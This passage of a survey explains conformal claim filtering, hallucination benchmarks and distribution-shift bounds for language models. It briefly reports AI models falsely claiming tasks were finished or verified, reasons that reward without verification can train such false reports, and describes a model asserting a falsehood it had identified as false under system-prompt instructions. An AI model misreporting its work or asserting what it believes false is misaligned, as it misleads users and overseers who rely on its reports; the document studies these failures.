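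If the developer can name the groups in advance, calibrating separately for each one solves the problem, though each group then needs its own labelled questions. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès give a more flexible method in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024). They use a threshold that depends on the prompt and fit it so that the guarantee holds for a whole class of groups or weightings of prompts at once, including overlapping groups.

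They also let the target level vary. A fixed target of 80% may leave most answers about obscure people empty. With a varying target, the program could keep more of such an answer and attach a lower figure, such as 60%. Within each chosen group of prompts, the success rate then matches the average stated figure. The user gets a more useful answer but has to read the figure attached to it.

### Why no filter can guarantee every single question

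An 80% guarantee for each individual question would be better still. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved in the early 2010s that this is impossible in any useful form without further assumptions. Their results concern prediction sets, but the argument also applies to a filter for claims if the guarantee must hold whatever the truth may be and each question is so rare that the calibration set almost certainly doesn't include it.

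1. Take any question and the model's answer to it. Compare the real world with one in which every claim in this answer is false and everything else is the same.
2. The calibration data almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the filter treats the answer in the same way.
3. In the second world, the filter can succeed only by deleting the whole answer. It must therefore do so with a probability of at least about 80%.
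4. It must then do the same in the real world, even if every claim in the answer is true.

This applies to every question, so the filter returns an empty answer about 80% of the time. A program that ignores the question, deletes the entire answer with probability 80% and otherwise leaves it unchanged would also satisfy the guarantee.

The proof fails for questions that recur often, because the calibration data then contain their answers. It also fails if the developer can assume that similar questions have similar error rates. The assumption may well be true, but conformal prediction was attractive because it didn't need one like it.

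### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

If the new questions come from a different distribution, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration questions. The loss is limited when the shift is small. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. "The filter succeeds on a new question" is one such event, so a shift of size ρ can lower its probability by at most ρ, as *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* proves for its own setting. The guarantee becomes

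success rate ≥ 1 − α − ρ.

If one question in ten now comes from a new topic, ρ is at most 0.1, and an 80% target still guarantees 70%. If all the questions come from a topic missing from the calibration set, ρ is 1 and there is no guarantee. A testable learner could reject such a domain, but a conformal filter keeps filtering claims as before and gives no sign that its stated rate no longer applies.

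The proof uses only the score of each answer's most confident false claim, so the guarantee still holds after a change of topic if the distribution of these scores stays the same. A developer can't check whether it has stayed the same without knowing which claims are false in the new domain.

*C-GRPO* (2026), which builds a conformal threshold into reinforcement learning, includes one test. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the threshold was set using the same source, with a target success rate of 88%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the success rate stayed well above the lower bound for a shift of that size. This is weak reassurance, because the bound falls far below 88% when the shift is large.

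Chen and colleagues report less favourable results for conformal factuality. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target under distribution shift, and distracting material also undermined the guarantee. They conclude that the calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. Moon's confidence thresholds had the same weakness when the questions changed.

### Repairing the guarantee with weights

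Importance weighting can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. Each calibration question gets the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), and the threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches a share 1 − α of the total, which includes the new question's weight.

In the example with nine questions, suppose the two highest scores, 0.71 and 0.90, came from questions about obscure people, which make up 20% of the source domain but 50% of the target. Each of these two questions then has a weight of 2.5, and each of the seven questions about famous people has a weight of 0.625. The nine weights add up to 9.375.

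- If the new question is about a famous person, the total is 10 and the target of 80% requires a weight of 8. The scores up to 0.71 have a combined weight of only 6.875, so the threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.90.
- If it is about an obscure person, the total is 11.875 and the target requires 9.5. All nine questions together fall short of this, so the program must delete the whole answer.

Repairing the guarantee therefore means discarding true claims, and the loss is greatest for the questions that the calibration set represents worst. More calibration questions about obscure people would reduce the loss.

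The repair also works only if the weights are correct. They are hard to estimate for free text, because a classifier can often separate two domains almost perfectly, which makes the estimated ratios either close to zero or enormous. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) is one attempt to adapt conformal prediction to language models in this situation. Covariate shift must hold too, and reweighting old questions cannot reveal that a correct answer has changed since calibration. A developer who can arrange checks of a few hundred answers from the target domain can calibrate on those instead, without weights or any assumption about how the two domains are related.

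## How often do current models state falsehoods, and do the theorems predict it?

Apart from filters that delete doubtful claims, none of the methods so far gives a usable rate of false statements for a chatbot, so evaluators measure it by asking questions and checking the answers. On the AA-Omniscience test, models' hallucination rates in 2026 ranged from 1% to 94%. Models do differ a great deal, but these rates are easy to misread because they are calculated only over the questions a model did not answer correctly.

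### What AA-Omniscience counts

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources, and the tested models must answer from memory, without web search. The researchers' employer, the independent tester Artificial Analysis, publishes the results.

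The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the same weighting as in the SimpleQA runs with a penalty of 1. A program that always abstained would score zero.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The share of all questions that a model answered wrongly is this rate multiplied by 1 minus the accuracy. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev that quotes the company's figures, gives the model's hallucination rate as 86%. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (0.43 × 0.86).

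The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%, because the rate excludes correct answers. If the model then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 20/25, or 80%, although it still makes only 20 errors.

News reports often get the denominator of the hallucination rate wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions in this test. Artificial Analysis lists 22% for a version of that model, but as a share of the responses that were not correct.

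### The latest results

The table converts three results into shares of all questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | about 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most 2.3% |

The figures for Fable 5.1 follow from its accuracy and its main score of 43. Those for Gemini 4 Carbon are second-hand, reported by Voss, and are based on a different set of questions. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong, so rates from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

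Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates on the new questions of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest. A hallucination rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to 30% of all questions if accuracy were 50%, and to 18% if it were 70%.

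Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025 the best main score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026 the best was 44.

Developers also run the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one network with two sets of safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on the public questions without search. The shares of right and wrong answers can't add up to more than 1, so at most 21.5% of the answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 43, or 0.43 on the same scale. The scores may differ because the public questions were easier, because some of them leaked into the training data, or because Fable's stricter safeguards interfered. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

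### Long answers and supplied documents

The error rate for long answers depends on whether one counts claims or whole responses. Aigazine reports both rates from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, an older model that OpenAI tested on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible because, if each claim has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven claims has a 5.5% chance of containing an error.

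Summarising tests whether a model is faithful to a source, and the model needs no search because the prompt contains the article. Voss cites July 2026 results from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, with hallucination rates of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is much older than GPT-5.4.

Anthropic also looks for errors about the conversation. In its automated audit, two investigator models each put a Claude model through about 2,100 scenarios, for a total of about 4,100 investigations. Anthropic then reports average scores for the Claude model's behaviour. "Input hallucination" means misrepresenting a file, a tool's output or something the user wrote earlier. A "false completion claim" means reporting that a task is finished, successful or verified when it isn't. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier Claude models on both. The scores combine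 how often a behaviour occurs with how serious it is, so they are not error rates.

Some misleading answers contain no false statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that its November model cited literature "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A test that only checks whether a cited paper exists would miss the shallow citations.

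### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that had no valid solution as written or contained a trap, such as a misspelled package name. Some asked for something a theorem rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package that does not exist. The models also received 91 nearly identical requests that were solvable.

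Across the 270 requests, the models hallucinated in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. In the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, such as by correcting the misspelled name. A response that warned of the problem but still supplied the code counted as a hallucination. About two thirds of the hallucinations, or roughly 36% of all responses to these requests, were confident fabrications with no caveat. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they were not cautious in general.

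| Type of request | Hallucination rate, models up to 7 billion parameters | Hallucination rate, models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | 84% | 32% |
| Names something that does not exist | 88% | 61% |

Larger models were thus much better at recognising impossible tasks than invented names. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. When asked for help with the fictional package "dotenv-vault-lite", it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This is dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

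Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 130 of 138 samples, so the grading is fairly reliable. But Dasu and colleagues wrote the requests to expose this failure and did not test closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 54% is not an estimate of how often programmers receive invented code.

### Errors that disappear when someone asks again

A model may give a wrong answer even when it has the fact. To check for this, Kim and colleagues propose repeating the question with different wording, instructions and settings for how the model picks its next word. They call the original error a semantic illusion if any attempt produces the right answer, and a confabulation if every attempt produces a confident wrong answer. In experiments with 30 rewordings, about ten were enough for fairly stable labels.

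They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two language models. The methods that reduce errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which often persisted even when the model received external knowledge. The detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident false ones, although users most need a warning about the confident ones.

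The labels have two weaknesses. First, Kim and colleagues classify a case as expressed uncertainty even if the model answers the original question with a confident falsehood, as long as it says "I don't know" to one rewording and never gives the right answer. Second, a model that is asked repeatedly can give a right answer by luck. Thirty independent guesses at a birthday have about an 8% chance of including the correct date, and thirty guesses at a yes/no question are almost certain to include the correct answer.

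The distinction still helps in judging the theorems. The singleton-rate bound concerns facts missing from the training data, and the memory bound concerns facts the model could not store. Neither explains an error that disappears when someone rewords the question, unless the later correct answer was a lucky guess.

### Which theorem fits which error?

| Error | Closest theorem | Why it does not predict the measured rate |
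|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a rare fact | Singleton-rate bound | Chatbots can abstain or search |
| Invented reference or package | Memory bound | The memory available for such names is unknown |
| Contradiction of a supplied document | General Is-It-Valid bound | Nobody has measured the classification error it requires |
| False claim about work done | Proof that accuracy scoring rewards guessing | The proof assumes that the grader knows the right answer |
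| Attempt at an impossible request | None that sets a minimum | Refusal is a correct answer |

AA-Omniscience comes closest to the setting of the singleton-rate bound because it tests knowledge of specialised facts without search. But the bound applies only to calibrated models, and a chatbot that has learned to abstain about obscure facts need not be calibrated in the sense the bound requires.

Invented references fit that bound less well, since Kalai and Vempala expected few real references to be singletons. The best-known evidence about invented references also gives no rate. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. This count depends on how often chatbots invent cases, how many lawyers use them, and how often someone checks the citations.

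The memory bound fits invented packages better, because recognising a real package name is a membership test like the one a Bloom filter performs. With 4 bits per real name, a filter could accept every real name and reject about 94% of random fictional ones. In Dasu and colleagues' study, models wrote code for correctly spelled fictional packages 94% of the time. A filter that accepted fictional names that often would need less than a tenth of a bit per real name, so either the models had stored almost nothing about which packages exist or they did not use what they had stored. The fictional names in the study were plausible, which makes them harder to reject than random ones. But models also hallucinated 21 percentage points more often when a request was phrased as routine work than when it was phrased as a question, which a shortage of memory would not explain.

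When a model contradicts a document in its prompt, the error isn't caused by missing facts, so only the general Is-It-Valid inequality applies. Using it requires the model's error rate at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, weighted as in the theorem. If that error rate is small, the minimum rate of unfaithful summaries that the inequality implies is close to zero.

False reports about completed work are similar. The record of what the model did is usually in its context, so an incentive is a more likely cause than missing information. The proof about guessing assumes a grader who marks wrong answers as wrong, so a guess earns credit only when it happens to be right. If a grader in reinforcement learning cannot check whether a model ran its tests, a false report that it did earns the same reward as a true one. This incentive is stronger than the one in the theorem, but how often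 it leads to false reports depends on the training.

A model may also state a falsehood it could have avoided. Anthropic tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, could make Mythos 5.1 contradict its stated beliefs. The model sometimes asserted that the moon landing was faked, although it had identified the claim as false and the request as low-harm in its written reasoning. Better knowledge would not prevent this error, and no bound based on missing facts or limited memory covers it.

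The theorems on computability don't force a chatbot to answer an impossible programming request falsely, because they limit the program that the user wants, not the reply. No program can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but a chatbot can say that no such program exists, and that reply is correct by Dasu and colleagues' standard.

### Why nobody can calculate a chatbot's rate from the bounds

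Calculating a minimum hallucination rate from the singleton-rate bound would require counting how often each relevant fact appears in the training data, in any wording. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model. Anthropic describes the training data of Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix that includes web text, private datasets and text generated by other models. Even with full access, the count would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic removes duplicates, which distorts the count, and because generated text may contain errors, whereas the theorem assumes the training text is true. Users' questions also differ from the mix of statements in the corpus.

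Even if someone established a singleton rate of 30% for the questions in a test, the theorem could not predict a chatbot's error rate, because nobody knows δ for a chatbot after post-training. Ignoring the small terms, the theorem would imply that the error rate plus δ is at least 30%. A model wrong on 24% of all questions would then have a δ of at least 6%, and a model wrong on 2% would have a δ of at least 28%. The theorem could therefore reveal miscalibration once the error rate had been measured.

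The product people use is often more than a single network. Search supplies facts that the training data lacked, so results from a test without search do not apply to a product that uses it. Fable 5.1 also has safety classifiers that can pass a conversation to an older Claude model. That model has different knowledge and a different tendency to abstain, so a bound for the main network would not cover its replies.

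### Do the measurements support a common minimum?

If all models had to make errors at some common minimum rate on a given set of questions, that minimum could not exceed the lowest rate measured. On the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1%, so it answered at most about 1% of all questions wrongly. A model that rarely answers can achieve this with little knowledge. But if Voss's figures are right, Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of questions correctly and at most 2.3% wrongly.

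Hallucination rates differ widely among models from about the same time. The June 2026 figures on arrowtsx.dev are 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These rates depend on both a model's accuracy and how it responds when it does not know an answer. Developers can change that response, so a high rate on this test is not evidence of a mathematical limit.

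The spread does not refute the theorems either. The diagonal theorems allow any error rate above zero on the questions people ask, and the singleton-rate bound allows a model with a large δ to make few errors. Testing that bound properly would require base models with known training data, as in Miao and Kearns's small experiments. Chatbots on a leaderboard differ in their data, their post-training and how often they abstain, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of missing facts.

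## How do deployed models fail in unfamiliar domains, and do the bounds predict it?

An error rate on a benchmark applies only to that benchmark's questions, so researchers have to test a model elsewhere to learn how it does there. Several recent studies tested language models in new hospitals, with new users and on reworded tasks. Some models lost little accuracy and others lost a lot.

### One model in two hospitals

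*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that assigns diagnosis codes to discharge summaries in Taiwan. The model is a version of BioMistral, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on one hospital's summaries from April 2019 to March 2021. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the model's codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

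| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 12,582 held-out summaries, same hospital and period | 0.798 |
| 10,688 summaries during live use, same hospital, late 2024 | 0.779 |
| Summaries from a second hospital, 2021–2022, no retraining | 0.636 |

The model's score fell about two points over three and a half years, and 16 points when the model was moved to another hospital. The live result may be slightly too high. By December 2024, the hospital's coders were using AI suggestions for 91% of summaries, and if their final codes served as the reference, the suggestions may have influenced those codes. The second hospital had a different mix of diagnoses, and its summaries often lacked the operation notes and pathology reports that were common at the first. Both hospitals structure their records by the same standard, which probably limited the drop.

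How much performance a medical prediction model loses at a new hospital varies widely between tasks. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), AI agents built such models, and the researchers then tested them on other patients. In a sepsis task, the models kept only 41–63% of their score at a new hospital. In a task with intensive-care data, scores hardly changed at new hospitals.

A stable average can also hide a serious failure. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports that language models trained mainly on notes about COVID patients remained accurate on notes about patients with implanted nerve stimulators. But Llama 3.3 70B detected every case of suicidal thoughts in one set of notes and only 80% in another.

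### New users and new wording

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied what happens when the people who write the prompts change. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on real prompts from one period, user group or place, and compared each with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the target domain. GPT-4o judged which response was better across 192 combinations of source and target.

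| What changed | Similarity of the prompts | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity measure, MAUVE, is close to 1 for prompts from the same distribution. The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average of the three loss rates, not a fall in accuracy. A model could lose 88% of its comparisons by a small margin each time. The experiment's design also makes the results for time milder, because the oracle's training data included both the earlier and later months. Even so, models lost more often as the gap between training and use grew.

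*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tests whether a model can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Rewording the sentences cut accuracy from 98% to 71%, and changing the language cut it to 83%. In another task, rewording lowered accuracy by only five points, and longer inputs lowered it by one.

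Some performance drops in new domains have little to do with training. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a classifier of patients' messages whose F1 score fell from 0.680 on one platform to 0.582 on another. Qwen2.5-7B, which had no training for this task, fell by 19.6 points. Unless its prompt favoured the first platform, the second platform's messages were harder for it to classify.

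### Hallucination detectors in new domains

Developers might accept a drop in accuracy if a detector still caught the errors. One common detector is a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is false. Researchers score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random true one; random guessing scores 0.5.

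Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that simple probes averaged 0.952 across three models and three datasets. When the probes for Mistral-7B were moved to another dataset, their average fell from 0.931 to 0.703, even after they had learned from 500 labelled examples in the new dataset. These probes judged ready-made answers that the model only read. In a small pilot with another model, the signal learned from ready-made answers scored 0.477, no better than guessing, on answers the model had written itself, which are the kind a chatbot's detector has to judge.

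Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the signal's direction, which changes between datasets. Most of the signal lies along the direction from the network's average internal state for true answers to its average state for false ones. These directions were nearly perpendicular across datasets, with a cosine of about 0.12 (1 would mean the same direction). The cosine was 0.85 between two halves of one dataset with different question categories.

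Other studies found similar failures. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across six domains, including law, finance and code. The study counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Its domains also used different types of task, so the test mixes a change of subject with a change of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that none of the detectors it examined beat random guessing on unfamiliar data.

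Detectors seem to work better on a new prompt style or text from a new model than on a new kind of question. In *HACK* (2025), probes' performance fell by less than 5% when they were moved to a different style of prompt. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also worked well on text from other models.

### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

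Failures of this type predate chatbots. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a sepsis model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, that missed two thirds of sepsis patients in an outside test. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built WILDS to study natural shifts systematically. It is a benchmark of ten datasets, including tissue images from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that source and target accuracy often rose together, in a nearly straight line after they rescaled the axes. The relationship was much weaker for the tissue images in WILDS. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which higher source accuracy sometimes went with lower target accuracy.

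Language models often show the same pattern. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes it and removes its effect before comparing test sets. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar text better than measures of the network's internal geometry did.

Dai and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. They compared nine systems, including older and smaller ones, using only the diagnosis section of each summary.

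| System | F1 score, first hospital | F1 score, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.780 | 0.620 |
| MedLlama2 | 0.774 | 0.616 |
| Mistral | 0.760 | 0.618 |
| Llama 2 | 0.749 | 0.605 |
| PLM-ICD | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.663 | 0.356 |
| BiGRU | 0.571 | 0.184 |
| HAN | 0.526 | 0.197 |
| BERT | 0.466 | 0.115 |

The systems rank in almost the same order in both columns, so a developer who chose the best system at the first hospital would also have had the best one at the second. Worst-case bounds can't support that choice, because they allow two rules with equal source error to have very different target errors. But a developer couldn't tell from the ranking how far a system's score would drop. PLM-ICD and PubMedGPT-2 were 1.5 points apart at the first hospital and 22 at the second. Predicting target scores with a fitted line requires labelled results from the target domain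 for at least a few systems.

### Tests of the bounds

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues should show how large the drop can be, since it limits target error to at most the sum of source error, half the divergence d, and λ. None of the language-model studies above estimated d for the model it tested. The closest tests used image classifiers. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) evaluated existing bounds that looked usable in practice and found all of them vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the allowance for limited samples.

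Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtain useful bounds by considering only the classifier in use, which is all a developer needs, rather than every pair of rules, as the divergence d does. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Their bound on target error is the source error, plus the critic's disagreement rate on the target, minus its disagreement rate on the source, plus a sampling allowance.

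In the earlier example with thresholds on a line, the best critic labels everything negative. This gives a bound of 0.5 before the sampling allowance, whereas Ben-David and colleagues' bound was at least 1. The new bound holds in both World A and World B, but it would be false if every target label were negative, because the learned rule's error would then be 1.

The method therefore assumes that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's labels. Rosenfeld and Garg checked this on 11 image datasets. With ordinary training, one version of the bound held in 99% of tests and differed from the true error by 15 points on average. Four earlier methods, which estimate the error without bounding it, differed by 7 to 11 points, but they underestimated the error in 70–88% of tests.

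The bound held in only 75% of tests when training had forced the source and target features to look alike. Such training removes the differences that a critic needs, much as subtracting 1 from every target input did in the threshold example. A poor search for the critic also underestimates the disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that this makes the bound look tighter when it may be false.

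### Did measured distance rank the failures?

Even a loose bound would be useful if larger distances reliably meant larger failures. In a favourable case, *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on the output of language models they had not been trained on. The harder it was for a simple classifier to tell two models' texts apart, the better a detector transferred between them, with a correlation of 0.755. This classifier test is close to how developers estimate d.

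Seegmiller and Preum's results are less favourable. Prompts from different places were far less alike than prompts from different user groups (MAUVE scores of 0.05 and 0.61), yet the loss rates were nearly the same, at 88% and 87%. A developer can compute a measure like MAUVE without labels, though it is not the same as d. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), a study of a conventional medical model, errors increased as patients became less similar to those in the development data. The increase was steeper at some hospitals than at others, so the same distance didn't imply the same loss.

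Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, asked language models to predict which of a classifier's answers were wrong. They used the predictions to rank 15 US cities by the classifier's accuracy on tweets, and 15 product categories by its accuracy on Amazon reviews. Gemma-3-12B's rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true ones for cities and about zero for products. Accuracy varied little between product categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so small errors in the accuracy estimates were enough to put the categories in the wrong order.

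Even a perfect measure of distance would leave λ unknown, because λ depends on the correct answers in the target domain. Predicting whether Lee and colleagues' probes will transfer poses a similar difficulty. Across six transfers between datasets, the probe's success had a correlation of 0.86 with the alignment of the two datasets' directions. (Alignment is the same whichever of the two datasets the probe was trained on, so the six transfers provide only three separate values.) But a developer can't find the target's direction without already knowing which target answers are false.

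λ concerns a single model's error in both domains, so good results in the target domain alone don't determine it either. Seegmiller and Preum's oracles did better on target prompts, but someone would also have to test them on source prompts and score their answers as right or wrong instead of better or worse.

### Obstacles for deployed language models

Even if a hospital labelled its own questions, it could not estimate d, because companies seldom disclose a commercial model's training data and the hospital would have no source sample for comparison. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that all clinical datasets are out of distribution for these models, and that traditional ideas of drift do not straightforwardly apply to them.

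The divergence d is also misleading when the training corpus is large, because it compares proportions of documents, while learning depends on the number of relevant examples. Suppose that one document in a million resembles a hospital record, in a corpus of ten billion documents. The model has then seen 10,000 such documents, which may be enough. But ½d would still be close to 1, because hospital records are easy to tell from other text.

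The target domain is just as hard to specify. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that inputs to a chatbot depend on users' choices, the model's own responses, the interface and the workflow. Future conversations may therefore not follow a distribution specified in advance. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, perhaps because people had learned what the models could do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* allows that a narrow workflow may justify a fixed distribution. Diagnosis coding at a single hospital is such a workflow, which may be why Dai and colleagues' model kept performing well there for years.

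Correct answers can change even when the questions stay the same. Suppose the correct answers to 5% of the questions a chatbot receives have changed since its training, as happens when officeholders change. The questions are the same, so d is zero. Any fixed set of answers is wrong about that 5% either before or after the change, so λ is at least 5%. A model that used to be perfect now gets 5% of questions wrong, which is the most the bound allows. Monitoring the questions would not reveal these errors, and the developer can measure them only by checking answers.

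The bound assumes that all rules are compared on one target distribution. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, break this assumption because their actions affect their later inputs. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file will see error messages that a more careful agent would not. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how such errors can compound in systems that imitate an expert. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and its first mistake leads to situations where it gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps, it will make about 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake had no effect on later steps. An agent that notices and undoes its mistakes will do better, but a test that contains only familiar situations cannot measure that ability.
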